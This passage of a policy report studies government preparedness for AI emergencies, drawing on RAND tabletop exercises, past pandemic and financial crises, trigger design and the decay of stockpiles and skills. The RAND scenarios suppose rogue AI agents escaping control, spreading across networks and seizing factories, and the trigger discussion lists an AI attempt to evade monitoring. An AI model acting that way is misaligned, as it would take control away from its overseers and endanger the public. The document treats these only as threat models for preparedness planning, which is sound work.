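In a tabletop exercise, participants say what they would do in an invented crisis. RAND has run more of these on advanced AI than most organizations. By October 2025 it had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. At two hours a run, that is about 13 or 14 players per run.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise, held in 2025, in which players acted as the American president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are spreading through the world's computers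 and taking over factories.

Players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both, so players looked for steps worth taking in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. A crisis plan could sensibly put these steps first, since officials can start on them before they know who was responsible.

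The players also doubted that the government could shut down selected systems rather than everything. They had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, and many of the robots might have come from foreign manufacturers. In all four runs, they wanted a back-channel to China on rogue AI to already be in place.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on exercises that RAND Europe ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France with Britain's AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet responding to criminals who were using a model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The state had publicly funded the model's developer, so ministers could not act against the company without admitting a failure of their own. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous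 the model was.

Then a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download and run, with few safety constraints. This made any leverage the ministers had over FlowGPT's developer useless. Without agreed thresholds, officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it, and in real life that debate would be part of D.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of an exercise about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The 119 participants gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. These would help against any pandemic, so a government could justify them without settling how dangerous AI is. Participants were less sure whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people misusing them.

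### How much the exercises prove

The groups were small and very different from a cabinet. Of the 50 participants in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. The other 17 were current or former officials, 11 of whom were in the same run. The organisers invited many of the participants because of their work on AI, and these people presumably take the danger more seriously than the average minister.

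RAND wrote both the crisis and the options that fictional staff presented to the players, so the results partly reflect what RAND thought to include. It also answered the hardest question for the players by telling them in the second turn that a rogue AI was responsible. Real officials might still be arguing about that months later. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a simulation that comes closer to that uncertainty, because its players had only ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control.

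A more serious limitation is that players face no real consequences for their mistakes. A minister who disconnected a power grid on a false alarm would probably lose office, but a player who does so loses nothing. The European scenario included political consequences in its story, but the officials' own careers were not at risk. The exercises are therefore very weak evidence about how likely officials are to use a prepared capacity in a real crisis. This exercise probability affected the value of preparing more than any other figure in the decision tree.

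The exercises are better evidence of gaps. When experienced officials cannot say which systems the government could shut down, the gap is probably real. But players who are asked what they wish they had will produce a long list, since none of them has to pay for it. A more informative test would give some groups a ready-made plan and others none, then compare their decisions. Smith and colleagues say later groups may receive such plans or additional capabilities.

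### Did earlier exercises lead to repairs?

Governments rehearsed pandemics on a much larger scale before Covid, and two of those exercises show what can happen to the findings.

Exercise Cygnus was a three-day British rehearsal for a severe flu pandemic in 2016. Its final report found the country's preparedness and response "not currently sufficient" for one. *Lloyd*, an article by Peters in the local government magazine The MJ, reports evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Whitehall kept the lessons secret from local government. Councils would have had to carry out much of the response, but they could not fix weaknesses that nobody had told them about. The government had at least three years between the exercise and Covid, so it cannot blame a lack of time.

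Officials could also agree about a weakness without fixing it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) describes a July 2019 letter in which Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, pointed out that the national risk assessment did not properly capture how one risk can set off another. The official responsible agreed to explore this, but the pandemic began first. The version of the assessment published in 2022 still did not appear to capture these links.

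British ministers ordered a lockdown in 2020 before anyone had properly assessed its side effects. Output fell by a quarter between February and April, partly because of the lockdown. The Robot Insurgency players also asked what their emergency measures would do to the economy, and nobody could tell them. A crisis plan should therefore include an estimate of each measure's side effects.

The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran in stages from January to August 2019 and simulated a flu from China that would make 110 million Americans ill. It covered 12 states and all ten federal health and emergency regions, according to IEM's *Pandemic Data for HHS's Crimson Contagion Exercise*. The health department (HHS) followed with its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* in October. The main findings included too little federal money and confusion about what each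 agency was supposed to do, according to Knowledge (XXG)'s copy of Wikipedia's article on the exercise.

The Trump administration did little about many of the lessons of Crimson Contagion, according to HuffPost, relaying the New York Times. But only four and a half months passed between the end of the exercise's final stage on 16 August and 30 December, when American health officials learned of the outbreak in China (Senate Homeland Security Committee, 2022). That was too little time to get new money through Congress or rewrite the law on who leads. Crimson Contagion is therefore weak evidence of whether governments act on what they learn, and Cygnus better shows that they often don't.

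Even if both countries had made every repair, they would have been prepared for flu rather than Covid. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* mentions criticism of the British government for basing its early response to Covid on a flu plan. Responding to an AI crisis with a plan written for cyber incidents could go wrong in the same way, which is a reason to vary the scenario between exercises.

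Some reports are also too guarded to be much help. The National Academies say that the United States has no standard method for reviewing an exercise, and that fear of legal liability is one of the obstacles to useful reviews.

The Inquiry's recommendations are meant to make inaction visible. They include holding a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, publishing the findings within three months and an action plan within six, and creating an independent statutory body responsible for preparedness. In its June 2025 update, the UK Government (2025) marked a separate recommendation on preparedness reports as closed, but not the ones on holding exercises and publishing their lessons.

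For AI, the reporting deadlines seem about right, but three years between exercises is too long. RAND set Robot Insurgency 12 to 18 months in the future, and those dates have already passed. Publication is also harder, because an exercise may reveal weaknesses that an attacker could use. That could justify withholding some details from the public, but not from the hospitals, councils and companies that have to fix the weaknesses.

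## Historical cases: prepared responses that went unused, and some that were used

Past emergencies can show whether officials will act when their own careers are at risk, which exercises cannot. The eight prepared responses below come from refugee policy, defence, public health and finance. Governments used some and not others, and one had its effect without being used.

| What was prepared | Trigger | Who had to decide | What happened |
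|---|---|---|---|
| EU Temporary Protection Directive, 2001 | A "mass influx" of displaced people | A qualified majority of EU governments, after a Commission proposal | No activation in 2015, activation on 4 March 2022 |
| EU Battlegroups, ready since 2007 | None fixed | Every EU government | No deployment |
| British emergency powers, 2004 | An urgent emergency that existing law cannot handle | Senior ministers, then Parliament within seven days | Ministers chose other laws in 2020 |
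| US pandemic playbook, 2016 | Questions to ask at each stage of an outbreak | The White House | Officials did not use it in 2020 |
| World Bank pandemic insurance | Seven conditions, all at once | Nobody | It paid out after 17 April 2020 |
| US Treasury bank rescue plan, April 2008 | The Treasury's judgement | Congress | A rescue law on 3 October 2008 |
| British draft pandemic bill | A severe pandemic | Parliament | The Coronavirus Act on 25 March 2020 |
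| European Central Bank bond-buying programme, 2012 | A country enters a rescue programme | The bank's governing council | No purchases, but borrowing costs fell |

### The same refugee law in 2015 and 2022

The EU adopted the Temporary Protection Directive after the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Once governments activate it, everyone in a named group of displaced people can stay and work immediately, without waiting for a decision on an individual asylum claim. The condition for activating it is a "mass influx", but the directive doesn't define how many people that means, so governments can argue about whether one has happened.

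In 2015 nearly a million people reached Greece, most of them Syrians, but the directive was not activated. The legal scholar Meltem İneli-Ciğer writes on the EU Migration Law Blog that governments had also not used it when people fled Tunisia and Libya after the Arab Spring. By 2020 the European Commission considered it obsolete and proposed repealing it. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Commission proposed activating the directive on 2 March, and ministers agreed unanimously two days later. The decision covered every member state except Denmark, which passed a similar law, according to the Migration Policy Centre. By late April 2023, about five million people had registered under the directive or a similar national scheme.

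Trauner and Valodskaite (2022) attribute much of the earlier disuse to the decision procedure. A refugee crisis usually affects only a few member states, so most governments have little reason to vote for activation. That can't be the whole explanation, because activation needs only a qualified majority, as Küçük (2023) indicates, and governments found one for something harder in September 2015. In the middle of the crisis, they outvoted four countries to create a new scheme for moving asylum seekers out of Italy and Greece, instead of using the directive they already had. The EU planned to move 160,000 people under this and a related scheme, but moved about 35,000.

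Member states probably also disliked the protection the directive guaranteed. In 2015 most of them wanted fewer arrivals, and the guarantee might have attracted more. But Ukrainians could already enter without visas, so refusing them legal status would have done little to keep them out. *Why the Temporary Protection Directive was Activated* (Westlund and Chernenko) finds that the EU justified activating the directive mainly by appealing to solidarity, humanitarian need and political responsibility towards Ukraine.

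The directive had the same wording and the same voting rule in both years, so neither can explain the difference alone. The vague trigger may even have helped in 2022, because ministers could act eight days after the invasion without waiting for arrivals to reach a set number. The biggest change was in whether governments wanted the result. Anyone estimating how likely a government is to use an AI power should therefore ask which companies it would hurt, and how ministers would feel about hurting them, before examining how it is drafted.

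### A force that any government can veto

The EU decided in June 2004 to create Battlegroups, units of 1,500 troops that could deploy within five to ten days (Meyer, van Osch and Reykers, *From EU Battlegroups to RDC*, 2024). They reached full operational capability on 1 January 2007, according to the EU's security research institute (EUISS, 2013). Finabel (2024), an organisation for cooperation between European armies, reported in November 2024 that the EU had never deployed them. Meyer and colleagues count several opportunities to do so.

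Deploying an EU Battlegroup requires the agreement of every member state. Eurocorps' *EU Battlegroups* attributes the lack of any deployment to problems with political will, usability and financial solidarity. Countries take turns on standby, and those that send troops have traditionally paid most of the cost, so a government asked to deploy can veto a mission it would largely have to pay for. A country that acts alone at least controls the mission. France sent its own forces to Mali in January 2013, and Finabel says that member states often preferred to act alone or form coalitions outside the EU.

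Unanimity is a demanding rule even when most governments are willing. Suppose each of 27 governments independently has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing to a deployment. The chance that all of them agree is

0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25.

If each of 27 governments independently has a 98 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 58 per cent. Governments influence one another, so this figure is too low for a crisis that they all see in the same way. Ukraine was such a crisis, and all 27 governments agreed within two days, although the directive did not require unanimity.

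The veto is only part of the explanation. *The EU Rapid Deployment Capacity* (2024), from the Polish research centre OSW, gives lack of political will as the main reason, but adds that the Battlegroups lacked air transport and reconnaissance and could not be used without them. So although the Battlegroups were certified as ready, they were not ready in the sense that matters here.

The EU has since built a larger successor, the Rapid Deployment Capacity, with up to 5,000 troops. *Common Security and Defence Policy* (2025), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), announced on 20 May 2025 that the force was operational and that using it would still require a unanimous decision. The milestones listed in EEAS's *European Union Rapid Deployment Capacity* (2026) include a funding agreement in November 2024 and four live exercises up to June 2026, but no deployment. The reform addressed size, equipment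 and money but kept the veto. If governments use the new force, that will be decent evidence that the obstacles were money and transport rather than the veto.

### Britain's choice of emergency law in 2020

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make emergency regulations on almost anything that Parliament could legislate about. They have to pass three tests, known as the triple lock:

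- An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
- The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it.
- The need is urgent, and relying on existing law would risk serious delay.

The explanatory notes to the Act give an epidemic as an example of an emergency. Yet on 2 March 2020 COBR, the government's emergency committee, concluded that ministers could not use the Act because "there is still time to legislate", according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*. Officials expected the pandemic to peak in about eight weeks, but the prime minister announced a lockdown three weeks after COBR's decision.

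Michael Gove, then a senior minister, said the Act was for a "bolt from the blue", not a developing threat. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government's handling of Covid-19* (2020) disputes this reading, as did all the legal experts the committee asked. The urgency test concerns existing law and does not mention bills Parliament might still pass. *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK* (Moosavian, Walker and Blick, 2021) adds that Part 1 of the Act requires local bodies to plan for emergencies, which would make little sense if a foreseen emergency didn't count.

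On the government's reading, preparing one option can weaken the case for using another. Officials had drafted a pandemic bill in advance, which made fast legislation possible, and this possibility became the main argument against using the emergency powers.

Political risk, as well as legal doubt, discouraged ministers from using the Act. The Cabinet Office warned the prime minister in a briefing that this would be the Act's first use and "would undoubtedly signal lack of grip". According to another note, people might see it as an overreaction or as a failure to prepare. Ministers could therefore expect to be blamed for both at once. This problem gets worse the longer a power goes unused, because its first use looks more drastic.

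The Act's safeguards also deterred ministers. Regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make them again. The Paymaster General, Penny Mordaunt, mentioned both limits when she defended the decision, which the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee found troubling. For the lockdown, ministers instead used the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which lets urgent regulations stand for 28 days, not counting recesses, without Parliament's approval. The first lockdown regulations took effect on 26 March, and the House of Commons debated them on 4 May.

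Passing over the 2004 Act probably caused little delay, since ministers got their lockdown as soon as they wanted it, but it did reduce scrutiny. A member of the Lords Constitution Committee, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 and the Use and Scrutiny of Emergency Powers (Constitution Committee Report)* (2022), argued that using the Act, or writing a lockdown power into the new law, could have brought more scrutiny. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, also came to think that a future pandemic would call for one set of rules across the country, but Mark Drakeford, who led the Welsh government, preferred the public health powers because devolved governments were closer to local conditions.

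The government was partly right to prefer primary legislation, which was the better tool for giving Scotland and Northern Ireland their new powers and for the job support scheme that eventually funded 11 million jobs. An expert witness told a UK parliamentary committee that it would have been hard to grant those powers through emergency regulations, and untenable to renew them every month. The Commons committee's proposal to use the 2004 Act as a stop-gap while Parliament examined a bill properly would still have allowed for that legislation. The Inquiry later recommended reviewing whether the Act could serve as an interim framework, and in March 2026 the UK government agreed to explore this in a review due by March 2027.

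### The draft bill that became law

The Coronavirus Act is the clearest British success among these cases. It grew out of Exercise Cygnus. Officials acted on at least one lesson of that rehearsal by drafting a Pandemic Influenza Emergency Bill, which they kept ready. COBR asked for plans for an emergency bill on 5 February 2020, the health secretary saw the draft two days later, and the Act became law on 25 March, 49 days after the request. A senior health official told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the early work played a key part in leaving enough time.

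A prepared draft still needs a lot of work. Edward Argar, a health minister, said that adapting this one took three and a half weeks of "very intense" drafting. Parliament then passed the bill, which ran to more than 300 pages, within three sitting days of its introduction. Moosavian and colleagues call its contents shabbily drafted and argue that ministers used many of the powers very little. The Act also contained no lockdown power specific to Covid, although Parliament was considering the bill on the day the prime minister announced the lockdown. The lockdown relied on an Act from 1984 instead.

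Drafting a bill in advance can also reduce scrutiny, since members of Parliament may first see it in the week they have to vote. The Lords committee recommended consulting Parliament on contingency drafts while there was still time. In the *Government response to the Lords Constitution Committee's report on COVID-19*, UK ministers promised only to "always endeavour" to provide such opportunities. For AI, a legislature could hold hearings on a draft emergency bill when there is no crisis. That would give up some secrecy, but a reserve power over companies hardly needs it.

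### A payout that waited for seven conditions

After the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the World Bank designed the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money to poor countries quickly. It sold bonds to investors, who earned interest but would lose some or all of their money if a pandemic met stated conditions. World Bank (2020) dates the launch to 2016. *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020), by the Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns on the bank's policies, dates it to 2017, when the bonds were sold.

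Releasing this money took no political courage from ministers, because it depended on set conditions. These covered cases, deaths and the number of countries affected, and one required 12 weeks to have passed since the outbreak began. Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* explains that all seven had to hold at once. Meenan's *The future of pandemic financing* reports that they did by 17 April 2020, which released $195.84 million. By then the virus was established in most countries. The bank had passed on the whole sum by 30 September. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank's Early Support to Addressing COVID-19* judged the funding "small and not rapid".

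The conditions were rigid because investors wanted them that way. Good Authority explains that investors need exact rules to work out their risk, while people responding to an outbreak need flexibility because nobody can predict its course. The facility therefore also had a cash window that officials could use at their discretion. The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people. The insurance paid nothing because almost all the deaths were in one country, but the cash window did pay.

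Meenan points out that the bonds paid out more than the public had put in, although investors had also received almost $100 million in interest by the end of February 2020. The public money was therefore not wasted in the ordinary sense, but the payout came too late. Devex argued that the bank could fix this with simpler rules and smaller, earlier payments. Instead, the bank abandoned plans for a second bond, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020), and closed the facility in April 2021.

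A rule that seven conditions must all hold has the same weakness as a rule that 27 governments must all agree. In an invented example, each of seven indicators has a 90 per cent chance of showing a real emergency in time, and a 5 per cent chance of raising the alarm when there is none. If the indicators are independent, the choice of rule makes an enormous difference:

| Rule | Real emergencies caught in time | Chance of a false alarm |
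|---|---|---|
| All seven indicators | 48% | Almost none |
| Any four of the seven | 99.7% | 0.02% |
| Any one of the seven | Almost all | 30% |

Real indicators move together, so the middle rule would do less well than this in practice, but it is still likely to be better than either extreme. A government that wants a precise trigger for an AI emergency could list several signs, such as a failed safety test, a break-in at an outside company and an attempt to evade monitoring, and act when a stated number of them appear. This would keep most of the certainty of a rigid trigger without letting one missing statistic delay the response.

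### Plans that changed hands, and one that didn't

In 2016 staff at the National Security Council, which advises the American president, wrote a 69-page playbook for outbreaks of dangerous diseases. For each stage of an outbreak, it listed the questions to ask, the decisions to make and the agencies responsible. Politico reported in March 2020 that the Trump administration had not followed it. Officials answered that newer plans had replaced it. That may be partly true, but two months later Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, claimed that the Obama administration had left no plan for a pandemic, and then had to admit that it had.

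The playbook was advice with no legal force, so new officials did not have to read it. A change of administration removes the people who know why a plan was designed as it was, and gives their successors a reason to prefer their own plan. It is hard to say how much difference the playbook would have made, since a president who doubted the danger could have read it and still waited.

In April 2008, a month after the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed, Treasury officials Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel wrote a short memo called the "Break the Glass" Bank Recapitalization Plan. It mainly proposed that the government buy up to $500 billion of mortgage-related assets from banks, but it also listed alternatives, including buying shares in the banks. The Treasury had no authority to do any of this and did not expect Congress to grant it until there was a crisis.

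Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. The Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion within days, the House voted the bill down on 29 September, and a revised version became law on 3 October. Eleven days later, the Treasury announced that it would spend $250 billion on bank shares. The memo's main proposal had shaped the law, but officials started with one of its alternatives, so having several worked-out choices was more useful than having a single perfect plan would have been.

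The officials who wrote the memo were still at the Treasury under the same secretary five months later, and Kashkari went on to run the rescue programme. But the playbook was more than three years old when Covid appeared, and a different party held the White House. With only two cases, we cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of the election. The Treasury also had strong institutions to work through. Chatham House concludes from the financial crisis that emergencies speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. It seems sensible for each new minister to rehearse an AI crisis plan and sign it again within a few months of taking office, so that it becomes the minister's own.

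### A promise that nobody had to keep

The European Central Bank's bond-buying programme, called Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), achieved its aim without a single purchase. In the summer of 2012, investors feared that Spain and Italy might default or leave the euro. Such fear is self-reinforcing because investors who expect others to stop lending demand higher interest, which makes default more likely. On 26 July Mario Draghi, the bank's president, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. On 6 September the bank set out the programme's terms. It could buy the short-term bonds of any country that accepted a rescue programme and its conditions, with no limit fixed in advance.

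No country applied. The interest rate on Spain's ten-year bonds fell from more than 7.5 per cent in July to a little over 5 per cent by the end of the year. Investors no longer had to fear that other investors would leave, because a buyer with unlimited money stood ready. Some of the fall may have had other causes, such as European leaders' agreement in June to supervise banks jointly. But most of the fall came so soon after Draghi's speech that the promise was probably the main cause.

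A reserve power over AI could have some of this effect on companies, which the decision tree included as deterrence. However, everyone knew that the central bank could create euros, whereas a company might reasonably doubt that a ministry with no testers would ever use a power to suspend a model. The threat of suspension can also lead a developer to be more careful, but it can't prevent an accident that the developer's engineers failed to foresee.

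### Why the famous cases mislead

The failures above don't show that prepared responses usually fail, because failures are more likely to be recorded than successes. Investigators of disasters report the unused plans they find, but a flood plan that works rarely leads to an inquiry.

Suppose governments have a prepared response for each of 20 emergencies and use it in 15 of them. Historians then write about all five cases in which the response went unused, but only one in which it was used. A reader of their books would estimate the exercise probability at one in six, when it was three in four. These numbers are invented, but the same bias applies to any list of well-known cases, including the one in this section.

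The Battlegroups' record of disuse is discouraging, but it is a small sample. Suppose they had five real opportunities and governments passed up every one. An option with a 35 per cent chance of being exercised at each opportunity, the break-even value in the decision tree, would still go unused all five times in about 12 per cent of cases.

Some powers also go unused for good reason. There may have been no emergency, officials may have had a better option, or the threat of using the power may have been enough. Moosavian and colleagues report that an official review in 2017 concluded from the fact that Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act had never been used that planning under Part 1 had succeeded. That was reasonable at the time, but it could also have hidden the problem that emerged in 2020, because a lack of use doesn't show whether ministers have never needed a power or would not use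 it even if they did.

Calling disuse a failure requires showing that the emergency came, that the option would have done better than what the government did instead, and that someone with authority knew about it. The World Bank's insurance is the clearest failure, because the money was meant to arrive early and did not. Whether the refugee directive's disuse was a failure depends on whether one thinks Europe should have offered Syrians protection in 2015. For the Battlegroups, one would have to show that a given mission would have gone better with them, which is harder than showing that they were not deployed.

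### Lessons for designing triggers

One common proposal is default activation, in which a step follows automatically when its condition is met unless somebody stops it. In banking, according to Chatham House, regulators score the largest banks, and any bank that passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. The World Bank's insurance also worked automatically, but it shows that preventing officials from hesitating doesn't help if the condition is badly chosen. The cases therefore support default activation only for steps that take little effort and are easy to reverse. For example, a report of a serious AI incident could automatically trigger a crisis committee meeting, an alert to allied governments and access to the model for official testers. If the report proved wrong, the government would have lost a day's work, whereas mistakenly shutting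 down a model that hospitals use could do serious harm.

The evidence is better for graduated steps. The insurance paid nothing for Ebola in Congo, but the smaller, more flexible cash window did pay out. The Treasury succeeded with a list of alternatives. The Coronavirus Act let ministers switch individual provisions on and off, and most of them expired after two years. Britain's 2004 powers had no milder first step, so their first use was bound to look drastic. An AI law could start with a demand for information, then move to a compulsory test, then to limits on some of a model's capabilities, and finally to suspension. Officials would use the early steps fairly often, so the law would not go unused. But a nervous minister could stop at any step, so the law should set a date by which officials must decide whether to go further.

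Naming one person to decide reduces confusion about who should act, but it doesn't overcome reluctance to act. Northern Ireland had a civil emergency protocol that either the first minister or the deputy first minister could activate. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, nobody activated it until 18 March 2020. One of the two later explained that they had been waiting for the health department to ask. When officials set up an emergency hub, only two of the 85 civil servants trained for it volunteered, and the head of the civil service could not order the rest to come. A named person with a duty to decide and the authority to call in staff would have removed both problems.

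British ministers knew they could use the Civil Contingencies Act and chose not to. The EU activated the refugee directive quickly in 2022, even though 27 governments took part in the decision. Where the problem is reluctance, the law has to change what the decider stands to lose. It could require ministers who decide not to act to give written reasons within a few days, so that they risk some blame for inaction too. This seems promising, but it wasn't tried in any of these cases.

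The British case also suggests that officials who can choose between a carefully limited power and a looser one will tend to choose the looser one, as ministers did when they used the 1984 Act. Legislators who want officials to use a new AI power, with its safeguards, should therefore bar them from using older laws for the same purpose, as the FRONTIER Act would for catastrophic risks.

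## Audits and budgets: how standby capacity decays and what it costs to hold

Even if ministers are willing to use a prepared response, it may no longer work. The best evidence comes from public health, where governments pay for supplies and factories they may not need for decades, and auditors later check what the money bought.

Standby capacity decays in four ways:

- Equipment ages. Masks expire and machines need servicing.
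- Skills fade when people don't practise them.
- Staff leave and take their knowledge with them.
- Plans and legal definitions go out of date as the danger, the technology or the responsible agency changes.

In the simplest model, a capacity loses the same share d of its readiness every year, so (1 − d)^t is left after t years. At 20 per cent a year, 33 per cent is left after five years. Small losses can add up to about this rate, because a response usually needs equipment, skills, staff and plans all at once. If each loses 5 per cent a year, overall readiness falls by almost 19 per cent a year.

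An emergency may come at any time, so average readiness over the whole period matters more than readiness at the end:

| Loss per year | Left after five years | Five-year average, never refreshed | Average if fully refreshed every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 78% | 95% |
| 20% | 33% | 60% | 90% |
| 30% | 17% | 47% | 84% |
| 50% | 3% | 28% | 72% |

The decision tree for five years of readiness assumed 70 per cent, which is the average for a capacity that loses about 14 per cent a year. The programme broke even at 49 per cent, so without refreshing, it stops being worth its cost once the yearly loss passes 28 per cent. If the capacity lost 20 per cent a year, the tree implies that yearly refreshing would be worth up to $880 million over the five years.

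Real capacity decays less smoothly than this. Masks all expire on the date printed on the box, and a small team can lose half its knowledge when one person resigns.

### The American stockpile before Covid

The United States keeps a Strategic National Stockpile of medicines and equipment to top up local supplies in an emergency. Between 11 and 24 March 2020, it shipped about 90 per cent of its supplies useful against Covid, including roughly 12 million N95 masks and 30 million other face masks. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023) concludes that staff distributed these supplies well but had far too few. Officials had bought supplies mainly for anthrax, smallpox, chemical and nuclear attacks, and flu.

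The plan behind those purchases was out of date. The law required a yearly review of the stockpile's contents, but the last one before the pandemic covered 2016. The interagency body that ran the reviews did not meet from 2018 to 2020, while its parent office reorganised. In October 2018 the health department moved the stockpile from one agency to another, apparently without a plan for integrating it. When Covid came, stockpile staff had to interrupt their work to explain to their new colleagues how they allocated supplies, and had to switch between two agencies' computer systems.

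The budget had stayed fairly flat since 2002 while Congress gave the stockpile more to do. A separate agency bought new drugs for the stockpile, which then had to store them and replace them when they expired, so each new purchase raised holding costs for later years. To save money, officials bought few of the supplies they expected to find on the open market, such as masks. That was sensible for a local disaster, but in a pandemic every hospital and government tries to buy the same masks at once.

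There is less evidence about ventilators. California's governor said that 170 ventilators from the national stockpile arrived in Los Angeles County not working, according to KQED, but one batch is weak evidence about the condition of the rest.

Other stockpiles had more obvious problems with ageing. Canada's public health agency threw out two million N95 masks a few months before the pandemic, after someone discovered that they had expired five years earlier. CJME reports that internal audits in 2010 and 2013 had already found that the agency sometimes kept no record of expiry dates. An audit of 144 emergency caches at American veterans' hospitals found that all but one had an expired item or lacked some type of protective equipment (FEDweek's *Pandemic Revealed that Some VA Emergency Supplies Were Expired, Audit Says*). This may overstate the problem, since a single expired item was enough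 to count against a cache.

### California's mobile hospitals

In 2006, worried about bird flu, California bought three 200-bed hospitals that it could deliver on trucks within 72 hours. It also stockpiled 50 million N95 masks, 2,400 portable ventilators and kits for 21,000 more beds, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Failure to Prepare is Endemic* (2020). The programme cost more than $200 million to set up.

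Five years later, with the state facing a $26 billion deficit, Governor Jerry Brown proposed cutting the $5.8 million a year spent on maintaining and storing $166 million worth of beds and equipment (HealthLeaders' *CA may auction off field hospital gear* (2011)). The hospitals accounted for less than $2 million of that annual spending. A legislator warned in the Los Angeles Times' *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011) that without maintenance the hospitals would be "as good as useless", because in a disaster staff would first have to recalibrate the instruments and update the medicines.

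The mobile field hospitals survived the first cut (ABC7 News, *State finds way to keep mobile field hospitals*). But by March 2013 their funding had become piecemeal, and the state had removed the only one in Southern California to save money (Idyllwild Town Crier, 2013). The state also gave away its ventilators. When Covid arrived, hospitals in the state had to ration masks and search for ventilators, according to a reporter who investigated the cuts (Center for Public Integrity, *Q&A*, 2020).

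The annual saving was about 0.02 per cent of the deficit and came to some $52 million over the nine years to 2020, less than a third of what the equipment had cost. The cut may still have been reasonable, because most standby equipment goes unused in any given decade. If a pandemic like Covid has a 1 per cent chance of arriving each year, as estimated in the vaccine factory model, spending $5.8 million a year is worthwhile only if the reserve prevents at least $580 million of harm when one comes. Working ventilators and tens of millions of masks could well have prevented that much in so large a state, but many of the masks would have expired by 2020 unless the state had also paid to replace them.

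### Vaccine plants with too little work

American vaccines against the 2009 flu pandemic came too late for most people, so in 2012 the health department contracted with three organisations to keep manufacturing sites ready: Emergent BioSolutions, Texas A&M University and a company that is now part of CSL Seqirus. The sites were supposed to be able to supply 50 million doses within four months of a flu pandemic. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the initial contracts for the sites and a packaging network totalled nearly $440 million.

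GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) distinguishes between *capacity*, meaning buildings and machines, and *capability*, meaning skilled workers, materials and reliable quality control. The programme bought capacity but produced too little capability, because neither the government nor drug companies gave the sites enough regular work. The sites had mostly made small batches before Covid, and they struggled with quality when the government asked for large ones.

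Emergent had the worst failure. A staff report by Democrats on the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that nearly 400 million doses had been destroyed because of Emergent's poor quality control, and a later update raised the total to 525 million (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022). Emergent received $330 million of public money before the government ended its contract, according to AP's *House panel alleges cover-up by contract vaccine maker*. Decay only partly explains the failure, since the plant may never have been ready and had a history of serious deficiencies that an inspector would have missed by only counting production lines.

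The health department is replacing the programme with a partnership with drug manufacturers, but in 2022 officials said they had only half the contracting staff they needed. GAO also found that the partnership had no sustainable source of funding. The Development Innovation Lab has warned that valuable capacity for mRNA vaccines, the kind that companies can design fastest, may be decommissioned. In August 2025 the department announced it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. These were development projects, so the decision cut research more directly than manufacturing capacity.

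### How fast skills fade

Psychologists usually measure lost skill in standard deviations. They take a group's average score after a period without practice, subtract its average score right after training, and divide by the standard deviation of the scores. A result of −1 means that the average person now scores below about 84 per cent of newly trained people.

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 such results from 53 articles. Almost no skill was lost within a day, but after more than a year without practice the loss was about 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations. At that point roughly nine in ten newly trained people would do better than the average person who had not practised. That estimate rests on only three results, and the losses at shorter intervals rise and fall unevenly, so the type of task may tell us more than the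 exact timing:

| Task or test | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 0.75 |
| Cognitive tasks | 1.15 |
| Scored on speed | 0.32 |
| Scored on accuracy | 1.00 |
| Retested in the same conditions | 0.94 |
| Retested in different conditions | 2.07 (four results only) |

Testing an AI model in a crisis is cognitive work in which accuracy matters, and the conditions will probably differ from those of any training course. All three are associated with larger losses of skill. However, 88 per cent of the results came from laboratories, where people often learn an artificial task that they have no reason to remember.

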